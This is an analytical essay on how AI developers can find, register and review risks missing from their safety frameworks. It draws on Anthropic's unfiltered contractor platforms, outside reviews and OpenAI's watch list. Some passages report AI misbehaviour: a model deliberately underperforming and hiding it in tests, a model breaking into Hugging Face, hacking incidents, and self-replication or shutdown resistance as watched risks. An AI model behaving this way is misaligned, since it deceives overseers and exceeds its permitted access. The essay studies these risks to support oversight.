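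Unpaid critics sometimes point out risks that a company may have omitted. thezvi, for example, objects that Anthropic's threat models omit cyberattacks and honest mistakes. A formal outside review can go deeper, but only where the company lets the reviewers look. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers only that section. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could question Anthropic's argument, but they couldn't search its systems for something the report had left out. They expect different terms in future.

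Anthropic gave one of its own models much wider access. An instance of Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes checking the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review called the draft candid but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one section. The review also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them.

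An AI reviewer is promising for this kind of search because it can read far more than a person can. But a model assessing models from the same family may share their flaws, as the review acknowledged. Neither this review nor METR's was a full effective challenge, because neither reviewer combined independence, access and the power to make Anthropic change the report.

### Inviting outside tips

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors at data-labeling firms were misusing its models. A few of them had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, a powerful model they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

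The tip shows how much time a company can save by hearing from the right person. To encourage such reports, a company could publish an address, accept anonymous messages, and promise contractors that they won't lose work for sending a tip. It shouldn't ask people to choose from the framework's risk categories, since the most valuable tips may not fit any of them. Somebody also has to read the messages and tell the senders what happened. Casar's office has asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about its hacking incidents, and a company that keeps a record of tips can easily answer such a question.

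Companies can also find omitted risks by checking whether they have the same problems as a competitor. Anthropic searched its old evaluations after OpenAI's problems, and it says it publishes its own failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

Tips are a poor way to find anything that outsiders can't see. A contractor might notice that a model answers questions it should refuse, but wouldn't know whether the company had included the contractors' platform in its risk assessment.

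### Eleven months without filters

The best-documented omission of this kind involves Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any conversations on these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

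The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic kept no list of conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of these firms couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms before April 2026.

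Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search what people had written in the affected conversations. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors it had asked to test the model's defenses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

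Neither The Next Web's detailed account nor thezvi's explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. The outside tip in April concerned the stolen key, and Anthropic fixed the filters the same month. One investigation may have led to the other, but neither account connects them.

Anthropic had published its February 2026 Risk Report while the filters were still off. In August it acknowledged that in that report it hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a "risk surface", meaning a place where harm could arise. It therefore revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

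The same report raised the misalignment rating, also from "very low" to "low", after the hacking incidents during tests. That change was separate from the new weapons rating, which corrected an old assessment that had left out tens of thousands of people with unfiltered access.

Anthropic rightly inferred that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If each gap of this kind had a one-in-five chance of being discovered in a given year, a company that found three in a year should expect that there were about 15 at the start and that about 12 remain undiscovered. Nobody knows the real chance, but the lower it is, the more undiscovered gaps a company should expect for each one it finds.

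The table considers whether each search method would have found the missing filters.

| Method | Would it have found the gap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lists | No | Anthropic already tracked biological weapons |
| Working backwards | Probably | A list of people who could use the models should include contractors |
| Open-ended testing | Only on the contractors' platforms | Elsewhere, testers would have met working filters |
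| Misuse records | Unlikely | The setting had also turned off the logging |
| Asking staff | Possibly | Someone chose the setting but may not have known its full effect |
| Outside tips | Possibly | A contractor might have noticed answers that the public product refused |

A routine check would have been faster than any of these. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending a safeguard something it should block and raising an alarm if that gets through. One such message a day on the feedback platforms would have revealed the problem in May 2025. But the company would have had to include those platforms on its list of places to check, and its February report suggests it might not have.

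### Telling a real search from a ritual one

A company can use every one of these methods and learn nothing, especially if the people searching wrote the original list and want to finish quickly. An outsider can look for signs of a real search: the company added risks to its list, named the sources of the candidates it considered, and recorded the ones it rejected.

The most obvious sign that a search for omitted risks works is that it adds new entries to the list. A company that searches four times and finds nothing may have a complete list, but it is more likely to have a poor search, given how many gaps have been found by accident. A team can easily add ten trivial entries, so an auditor should also ask whether any entry surprised the people responsible for the framework or led them to run a new test.

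When a company names its sources, readers can judge how much work it did and what it probably missed. If it writes "We interviewed two hospital security managers and read 40 incident reports from the past year," readers can see that it may have learned a lot about hospitals but nothing about power stations. They can't judge this from "We consulted experts," which could describe one informal phone call. Staff and informants may need anonymity, but the company can still give their roles.

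Rejected candidates are the hardest sign of a real search to fake. A company that reports only additions probably had those risks in mind before it searched. Suppose a search produces 60 candidates, of which 35 duplicate risks already on the list. The company adds five of the other 25 and rejects 20. If it publishes a sentence explaining each rejection, critics can dispute the weakest ones, and next year's team can check which reasons no longer hold.

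A company can also test how well its search finds omissions. Murray and colleagues planted three false probabilities to see whether a reviewer would notice them. A company could switch off logging on a minor system that handles only harmless data, without telling the search team, and see whether the team finds the gap. It could also give its 2025 records to a new team that hasn't heard about the feedback platforms and ask what is missing. If the new team doesn't find the platforms, the same method will probably miss the next gap too.

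## Recording and sizing omitted risks

Finding omitted risks achieves little if nobody acts on them, as happened with the auditors' warning at UBS. An AI company can make follow-up more likely by keeping a register of omitted risks, an up-to-date list of the risks it doesn't measure. Each entry gives the reason for omitting the risk, an owner, a rough size and a condition for reconsidering it.

The register proposed here adapts the lists of "risks not in VaR" that UK supervisors expect from banks. It does not describe what AI companies already do, though OpenAI has published something that covers part of it. Many organizations would start almost from scratch. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

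### What each entry contains

| Field | What to write | Too vague to use |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Who or what causes the harm, how, and with what result | "Societal risks" |
| Kind of omission | A missing category, route, place of use or interaction | "Other" |
| Reason for leaving it out | The fact or judgment behind the decision | "Out of scope" |
| Who decided | Names and a date | "Leadership" |
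| Policy said to cover it | The document, the section and what it requires | "Our usage policies" |
| Rough size | A low and a high figure, with the working | "Moderate" |
| Warning signs | Something the company can count, and how often | "We follow developments" |
| Owner | One person, by job title, with a deputy | "The safety team" |
| Next review | A date | "Periodically" |
| Condition for tracking it | A finding that would move it into the tracked set | "If it becomes significant" |

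Writing down the reason for omitting a risk lets somebody check later whether it still holds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If somebody had written, "We don't monitor this run because the model can't get out of its test environment," a colleague who saw the model do well on a hacking test could have challenged the entry.

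The register needs one field for the person who made the decision, who can explain it later, and another for the owner, who monitors the risk now. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The group's members serve one-year terms, so an entry that credits a decision to "the group" may soon refer to different people.

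Teams also change. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A company can keep track of a risk through a reorganization more easily if one person is responsible for it. Campos and colleagues call this person a "risk owner".

The policy field should point to a specific section, because a reference to a whole document can lead the reader back to the document they started with. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to other policies. OpenAI's later compliance document covers manipulation but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

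A warning sign prompts the risk's owner to look more closely, while meeting the condition for tracking obliges the company to act. If the risk is that a chatbot worsens users' delusions, the warning sign might be the number of complaints about this each month. The condition might be three credible reports, within one quarter, of users going to the hospital after long conversations with the chatbot. Neither requires a test of the model's ability, so a company can use both for risks that fail OpenAI's "measurable" criterion.

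### OpenAI's Research Categories

The nearest thing to such a register is OpenAI's watch list of five "Research Categories". For each one, OpenAI gives a definition and a "potential response":

- **Long-range autonomy:** if the model has also reached a threshold in a tracked category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment.
- **Sandbagging** (doing worse on tests than in real use): find a way to measure the model's true ability, or assume a cautious upper bound.
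- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** (copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources): make this a tracked category.
- **Undermining safeguards:** if the model has also reached a threshold in a tracked category, require evidence that the safeguards would withstand the behavior.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons:** strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

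The table compares these categories with the ten fields of the register.

| Field | Does OpenAI's framework include it? |
|---|---|
| Description | Yes |
| Kind of omission | No |
| Reason for leaving it out | Partly: specific reasons for three categories, a general one for the others |
| Who decided | Partly: rules about who decides, but no names or dates for each category |
| Policy said to cover it | For nuclear weapons only: refusal training and tests of it |
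| Rough size | No |
| Warning signs | No |
| Owner | No: the Safety Advisory Group receives the reviews of all five |
| Next review | "Periodically", with a review of the whole framework at least once a year |
| Condition for tracking it | No |

OpenAI's potential response to self-replicating models is to start tracking them, but it doesn't say what a model would have to do first, which explains the last row. If a model copied itself to another computer once in fifty tests, a reader couldn't tell whether that would be enough for OpenAI to start tracking.

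Sandbagging shows why such a condition matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which staff told the model to deliberately underperform and hide it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this. It openly reported the result, listing it among the most important safety points in its *Safety overview* (2026). But it hadn't said beforehand what result would make it track sandbagging, and in November it still wasn't tracking it.

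OpenAI could reasonably reply that Astra hid its ability because testers told it to, which is much weaker evidence of danger than a model doing so unprompted. A good register entry would therefore set separate conditions for ability and inclination. For example, if monitors missed more than half of the deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) in a test, OpenAI might have to widen its safety margins. If a model was confirmed to have sandbagged unprompted even once on a dangerous-capability test, OpenAI might move the risk into the tracked set.

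The Research Categories also cover only risks that OpenAI intends to study under the framework. A register would include risks it has left to other policies, such as persuasion. OpenAI could add the missing fields as part of its current work on new rules for safety documents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

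### Three entries beside a $100 million estimate

The invented company from the earlier example has estimated that its model adds $100 million a year to losses from criminals' cyberattacks. Suppose that a search then turns up three risks outside that estimate. Here are the main fields of their entries:

| Field | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Criminals use the model to pose as suppliers and send false bills | Amateurs attempt cyberattacks they couldn't have tried before | Several companies' AI agents react to one another and cause a power shortage |
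| Kind of omission | Missing category | Missing route | Missing interaction |
| Reason | Too small to count as severe | No past cases to estimate from | No method, and no access to other companies' agents |
| Policy | Ban on fraud | Filters against hacking requests | None |
| Rough size per year | $10–60 million | $0–200 million | Unknown |
| Warning sign | Accounts closed for billing fraud each month | Banned hackers with no sign of earlier skill | Number of customers whose agents trade electricity |
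| Owner | Head of fraud investigations | Head of cyber intelligence | Head of agent products |
| Condition for tracking | Estimated losses above $100 million a year | One confirmed successful attack | The company's agents place 5% of orders in any electricity market |

The company gets its range for A by estimating that the model adds between 200 and 600 successful frauds a year, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For B, it thinks that amateurs might make between zero and 400 attempts a year and that 1% would succeed, which gives between zero and four expected successes a year. Each success would cost $50 million.

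A and B together come to $10–260 million. The company therefore can't present $100 million as the total risk from its model, or even as the total cyber risk, since B is also a cyber risk. Adding A and B raises the estimate to $110–360 million, so the tracked risk could be anywhere from 28% to 91% of the total, before counting C. The company could accurately write, "We estimate $100 million a year from the risk we track and $10–260 million from two we don't. We can't estimate a third untracked risk, a power shortage caused by AI agents."

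C belongs in that summary even though it has no number, because readers would otherwise treat it as zero. Its owner can still track whether the risk is growing. If the number of customers whose agents trade electricity rises from 3 to 300 in a year, the risk has probably grown, even though nobody knows its original size. The owner could also invite other developers to test their agents together in a simulated market, which might eventually produce an estimate. If the company's share of orders reaches 5% before then, the company has to start measuring the risk regularly, even if the measure is crude.

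### Ranges, grades and totals

Grades are quicker to produce than ranges and easier to defend, but they have to stand for definite amounts. Suppose the company uses three grades: below $10 million a year, $10–100 million, and $100 million to $1 billion. Risk A fits the middle grade, but risk B could belong to any of the three. The company would have to record B under the highest grade it might reach, or readers would think the company knew more about B than it does. Grades also hide how small risks add up. Twenty risks in the lowest grade could together cost almost $200 million a year.

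Some harms don't fit a scale of dollars or deaths. When severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a scenario in words and setting a limit on its probability, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A register could use the same form for an estimate. For surveillance, the size field might read, "Between 1% and 5% a year that a government uses our model to read most of its citizens' private messages."

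Adding up the entries is simpler than adding up VaR figures because the entries are average losses per year, and averages can be added whether or not the harms occur together. But the company has to use each risk's average, not its most likely value. If there is an 80% chance that B costs nothing and a 20% chance that it costs $200 million, its most likely cost is zero but its average cost is $40 million. If A averages $30 million, the best single estimate of the total for all three sized risks is $170 million.

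The ends of the ranges are harder to combine. In a longer register with twenty entries of $0–10 million each, adding the ends gives $0–200 million. If the company is 90% confident in each range and its errors are independent and roughly normal, the total is probably between $78 million and $122 million. But one mistaken assumption, such as that criminals will be slow to adopt AI, could make all twenty estimates too low. Adding the upper ends allows for that, so it's the safer choice for a company that doesn't know how its errors are related.

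Taking only the largest entry makes sense when several entries describe the same losses. If one entry covers amateur attackers and another covers attacks on small hospitals, for example, adding them will count some attacks twice. Otherwise this method leaves out too much. In the longer register, it would give an upper end of $10 million instead of $200 million.

### What can stand in for capital

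A bank must hold extra capital for risks that its calculations omit. An AI company needs a comparable requirement, or nobody will have much reason to shorten the register of omitted risks. While risks remain on the register, the company could widen its safety margins, limit how people use the model, or monitor the model more closely.

A safety margin works best for risks with a numerical estimate. Suppose the company has promised that its model will add no more than $300 million a year in losses. If it counts only the tracked risk, it is $200 million under the limit. If it also counts the upper ends of A and B, it is $60 million over. It could strengthen its safeguards until the tracked risk falls to $40 million, but it would also have a reason to research B by studying amateur attackers. If it learned that they would make at most 200 attempts a year, B's upper end would fall to $100 million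 and the total to $260 million, which is within the limit.

OpenAI already uses a margin of this kind in its biological tests. On one set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of dangerous ability. But the model had refused to answer some questions fully. OpenAI counted those answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%. It can't adjust for sandbagging this way, because deliberate wrong answers look like honest mistakes, and counting every wrong answer as correct would give every model a score of 100%.

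Limits on use are more practical for risks with no number, such as C. The company could require a person to approve every electricity trade its agents make until it has tested them with other companies' agents. OpenAI similarly planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

A limit also has to apply at the right stage, because restricting customers would do nothing about a model that escapes during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately.

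Closer monitoring is useful when a company can see the harm developing on its own systems. Under the rules that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had gone further. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then decided case by case what could resume. A company could treat a newly discovered omission the same way, by stopping the affected work until somebody shows it is safe.

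All these measures make losses less likely, but unlike capital, they can't cover the losses that still occur. The incentives are also weaker, because a bank's supervisor can add risks to the bank's list, while an AI company would write its own list and choose its own penalties. The company should at least set the penalties before it knows which model they will delay.

### Objections to keeping a register

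A company that leaves B out of its total is in effect estimating it at zero, which is probably a worse guess than a range such as $0–200 million, even though critics can fairly call that range mostly invented. The greater danger is that people forget how weak the figures are. Signs of this in a register include narrow ranges with no working shown and unrelated risks that all have the same round number. The company can also check its ranges as evidence comes in. If it claimed 90% confidence in twenty ranges, about two should turn out wrong. If eight do, the estimators are overconfident.

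A court could treat a register entry as proof that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, so a company should take legal advice on how to word and store its register. But emails and meeting notes could prove the same knowledge without showing that anyone had considered the risk carefully. OpenAI has already committed to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for summaries of test results and recommendations. If lawyers get too much control over a register, the entries become vague and no longer name the people who made the decisions. For example, "Contractors can use our models without biological filters" might become "Access arrangements may vary across platforms."

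A published list of unguarded dangers could also help attackers, so the company can keep a full register and publish a shorter one. OpenAI does something similar with its safeguards. It publishes a summary of its internal report and shows the details of three biological and chemical attack scenarios only to selected outsiders.

In the example, the company could safely publish B, since everybody knows that amateur hackers exist. If it found a platform with no filters, it should keep that entry private until it had fixed the problem. But a company can use secrecy to hide neglect, so the public version should give the number of private entries and the date of the oldest. If that number keeps growing and the company never publishes entries after fixing the problems, it is probably withholding too much.

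A register can also grow too long for anyone to use. UK banks concentrate on the items that make up 90% of their charge, and an AI company could do the same. Suppose it has 300 sized entries whose upper ends add up to $1 billion, and the ten largest account for $900 million. It could write full entries for those ten and one line for each of the other 290, and assign a single owner to watch the total of the 290. It should also write full entries for the most worrying risks that nobody can size, such as C, because a ranking by size would leave them out. The register is too long if several entries describe the same harm, or if one person has to watch forty major risks.

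## Reviewing the list of omitted risks

A register of omitted risks goes out of date as models improve and people find new uses for them, so someone has to keep reviewing it. A reviewer can ask whether the company followed its procedure, whether its estimates are sound, and whether its list of risks is complete. A company can follow its procedure and produce sound estimates but still have a badly incomplete list.

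An auditor who checked Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report a month after it came out might have found that the right people had approved it and that it covered the required topics. A biologist might have confirmed that the filters against weapons questions worked well. Neither would have learned about the contractors' platforms where those filters weren't running, because the report didn't consider those platforms. To find that out, a reviewer would have had to ask who else could use the models.

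The table shows which questions the companies' existing reviews ask.

| Review | Procedure followed? | Estimates sound? | List complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance check | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's full outside review | Only decisions about redactions | Yes | Only if the reviewer raises it |
| METR's reviews of single sections | No | Yes | Not for the whole report |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group on Research Categories | No | Yes, for five listed risks | No |
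| OpenAI's yearly framework assessment | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Google's yearly framework review | Yes | Partly | Yes, but without an outside reviewer |

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models that were public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. These rules should reveal changes in a known risk fairly quickly.

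Anthropic's reporting requirements do less to reveal a missing risk. Each report has to give the company's criteria for choosing threat models and assess at least the four in the policy. It also has to discuss how safeguards, internal use of models and safety goals have changed since the last report. But it doesn't have to list the threat models that Anthropic added, dropped, or considered and rejected. Anthropic could satisfy the rule on criteria by writing, "We assess the risks we consider most catastrophic."

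Staff comment on a draft and look for gaps in the analysis, which could include a missing risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the decision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports the objection that these two can generally decide what they like, regardless of the report's conclusions. The main exception is a decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Such a decision also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board. Employees can anonymously report breaches of the policy, but leaving out a risk usually isn't a breach.

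An outside review is compulsory only when a report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a model that, in Anthropic's judgment, could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
- Its public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions.

The Trust can also request a review, but by mid-August it hadn't done so, according to The Next Web. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, calls the conditions for review narrow. The conditions also don't depend on whether a report covers all the major risks. If Anthropic published in full a report that ignored a major danger, the policy would not require an outside review.

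The first condition also relies on Anthropic's own assessment, which a reviewer might dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That may not be the threshold that makes a review compulsory, but a similar disagreement about the compulsory one would determine whether an outside reviewer ever saw the report.

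In a full review, the reviewer must address four topics besides the redactions: whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", how rigorous the reasoning is, which key claims the reviewer disputes, and how to reduce the identified risks further. The first and last cover only risks that Anthropic has already found. Under the third, a reviewer who thought of another way misalignment could lead to catastrophe could challenge an omission, because Anthropic claims in its August report that its threat modeling for misalignment is sufficient. That claim doesn't cover other kinds of risk. Reviewers may also publish any other concerns, including criticism of the choice of risks, as long as they don't reveal confidential information, but the policy doesn't ask them to review that choice.

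Once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check, so the third party could confirm that a report gave criteria for choosing threat models but wouldn't judge whether the criteria were good. None of Anthropic's rules therefore requires anybody outside the company to say which risks are missing.

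### What outside reviewers have done so far

Anthropic has invited more review than its policy requires. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the information is adequate and the analysis rigorous, which are two of the topics in Anthropic's policy.

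Reviewers' access has improved too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do their misalignment review before that and worked only from the report. METR received extensive non-public data as well for the automated research review in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any of its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

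For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, with access to their most capable internal models. A reviewer with access to several companies can notice when one overlooks a risk that the others monitor. But this pilot covered only misalignment in AI agents that the companies use internally, so it couldn't show whether any of them had neglected other risks, such as surveillance.

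Preparing for a review can reveal omissions even if the reviewer never asks about them. Anthropic's staff found three hacking incidents in their first search. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, they found a set of test runs that the search had missed, and those runs led them to a fourth incident, which had happened in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

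### Internal review at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews findings on the five Research Categories, the company's watch list. The group and several executives can propose changes to OpenAI's compliance framework. The group could therefore suggest a new risk, but neither role requires it to search for unlisted risks.

OpenAI reviews the compliance framework at least once a year, considering new model abilities, incidents and changes in the law. Its legal department oversees the review and, with other staff, decides which updates are needed. This makes sense for a document about compliance, but lawyers will tend to ask whether the law requires OpenAI to cover a risk, which is a narrower question than whether the risk is large.

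Two of OpenAI's rules would work well for omitted risks. OpenAI publishes its reasons for material changes within 30 days, so it would have to explain dropping a whole category of risk. When it accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and it could do the same for each risk it decides not to track.

Google reviews its framework at least yearly, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The review covers whether staff follow the framework and whether it is appropriate, and can lead Google to change its risk domains. Google comes closest of the three companies to regularly asking whether its list is complete. But it refers to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. It also doesn't promise to publish the risks it considers but rejects,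 so readers can't tell how much, if at all, last year's reviewers discussed surveillance.

### What laws and the White House accord add

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

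The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

| Rule | Who checks | Could the checker object to a missing risk? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer and the state; no annual outside audit | The state could, if the risk meets the law's definition of catastrophic |
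| New York's RAISE Act | The developer and the state; no annual outside audit | The state could, if the law covers the risk |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Only if the auditor judges the framework against the law as well as against itself |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, outside evaluators and EU officials | Yes, because searching for further systemic risks is itself a duty |
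| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Only if the terms of the work allow it |

An auditor's power to object depends mostly on the standard they apply. If a framework promises to test for biological weapons and cyberattacks, an auditor who checks the company against its own promises can object to a skipped biology test but not to a missing surveillance test. An auditor who checks the framework against a statute can object if it omits a risk the statute names. Under the EU Code, a reviewer could also object that the company never considered a risk that could plausibly be systemic, or gave a poor reason for deciding that a risk wasn't systemic.

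The six companies could settle this question themselves in the contracts they sign this month. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to work with "auditors or evaluators", and somebody hired to test models may have no reason to comment on the list of risks. In its contract, each company could ask the auditor to name up to five risks that it should have assessed but didn't. Such a clause would be more useful because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, a month after the hiring deadline, according to Reuters.

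### Who should review the register, and how often

A good review panel might have three members: an employee who knows the company's systems, a specialist from another field, and an outsider with no financial interest in the company. None of them should be responsible for the entries under review or have decided to omit the risks. To challenge omissions effectively, they should be able to add a risk to the register and order a first measurement of it, though they don't need the power to stop a release. If the chief executive overrules them, the company should publish the reason.

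The panel will miss more risks if more members have to agree before one is added to the register. Suppose the panel has three members, and each has a 60% chance of recognizing a serious risk, independently of the others. The panel will miss the risk about 6% of the time (0.4³) if any one member can add it, and about 35% of the time if two have to agree.

Letting a single member add risks also increases the number of trivial ones. If each of three members independently has a 20% chance of mistaking a trivial risk for a serious one, that risk gets onto the register 49% of the time when one vote is enough and 10% of the time when two are necessary. One vote is therefore enough for the register, where an entry might take an hour of work a year, but too few for the tracked set, where each risk requires regular testing and may delay a release.

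Annual reviews alone are too infrequent for companies that release models every few months. thezvi worries that even Anthropic's three-to-six-month reporting cycle is slow when new models arrive every two months. The panel should therefore review the largest entries every quarter and the whole register once a year. It should also meet after a serious incident, when a warning sign appears, or when the company makes its models available to a new group of people.

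Reviewing the list needn't take long. Suppose the register has ten full entries and 290 one-line entries. If each reviewer spends two hours on every full entry each quarter and five minutes on every one-line entry each year, each will spend about 104 hours a year, or less than three weeks' work.

### Rules for adding, keeping and removing a risk

The panel could use the following rules.

| Decision | What it requires | Who has to agree |
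|---|---|---|
| Add to the register | A plausible account of what causes the harm, and how | Any one reviewer |
| Keep on the register | A fresh check of the reason for omitting it and of its warning signs | The owner and one reviewer |
| Start tracking | The condition in the entry is met, or its best estimate exceeds that of a risk already tracked | Two reviewers |
| Stop tracking but keep on the register | A published reason, and one more result on the old measure | All reviewers and the chief executive |
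| Remove from the register | Written evidence that the harm is negligible or can't happen, or that another entry covers it | All reviewers |

A company should never remove a risk from the register just because it is hard to measure, another policy deals with it, or competitors ignore it too. These are common reasons for omitting a risk, and the register exists to keep track of risks omitted for such reasons.

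OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion in 2025 would have partly met these rules. Its argument that persuasion couldn't cause severe harm, as OpenAI defined severe harm, was a published reason to stop tracking the risk. But OpenAI didn't show that the harm was negligible, and its argument that society should deal with much of the problem amounts to saying that someone else's policy covers it. Under these rules, persuasion would therefore have stayed on the register, with an owner, warning signs and a condition for tracking it again. When the EU Code brought the subject back 13 months later, OpenAI would have had a year of observations to help it write the risk levels still missing.

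Anthropic's treatment of cyber risk fails more clearly. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, no longer listed cyber operations even as a capability to investigate. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may have come to see a cyber catastrophe as unlikely. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic dropped the category because its models would have passed every test of hacking ability. The risk would be small if the first explanation is right, but may be growing if the second is, and Anthropic could have told readers which was right in one sentence. If removing a risk from the register required a written reason, cyber risk would have stayed on it.

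It is harder to say whether Anthropic should now track cyber risk. Its models have entered real systems in four incidents. Anthropic (2026) also reports in its Public Benefit Report that defenders have used Claude to find over 33,000 serious security flaws in popular software. This is strong evidence of hacking ability but weaker evidence of expected harm, because attackers can't use flaws that defenders have fixed. The evidence seems enough to justify measuring hacking ability at every release and setting a level at which Anthropic has to reconsider its safeguards, but it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic should be ready to halt development over cyber risk.

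### Why removing a risk should be harder than adding one

A panel can do more harm by wrongly removing a serious risk from the list than by wrongly adding a trivial one. A trivial entry wastes a little time, but the next reviewers will see it and can correct the mistake. They may never think of a removed risk again, so the danger may go unwatched for years.

Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves each former goal with its original wording, target date and status. On October 6, 2026, for example, the company completed a goal on testing its own safeguards, and it removed the goal from the current list 13 days later. By contrast, the policy's change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for a summary. A similar archive for risks would show which ones Anthropic stopped covering,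 and why.

The main objection to making risks easy to add and hard to remove is that the list will grow. If a company adds 20 risks a year and removes 20% of the list each year, the list will settle at about 100 risks, the point at which it removes as many as it adds. If stricter rules cut the removal rate to 5%, the list will settle at about 400. The same reviewers would then have a quarter of the time for each risk, and might skim the important ones.

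Strict removal rules can also discourage people from adding risks. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Williams and Freund explain that under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Likewise, an employee may not mention a doubtful risk if they know the entry will be almost impossible to remove.

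These are good reasons to make entries easy to maintain and to merge duplicates aggressively. A company could also let an entry lapse after two annual reviews if its upper estimate is below a small fixed amount and nobody wants to renew it. It shouldn't let entries of unknown size lapse, since nobody has shown that they are small. The register would still grow, but mostly with one-line entries. The company can put a firm limit on the number of risks it tracks, because tracking a risk takes much more work than listing it.

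### Signs of a failed review

The easiest way to spot a cursory review is to check whether any entries have changed. If a company has released several models since the last review and no entry has a new estimate, a new warning sign or more recent evidence, the reviewers probably renewed the list without reassessing it. Identical wording alone proves little, because some risks stay the same for years.

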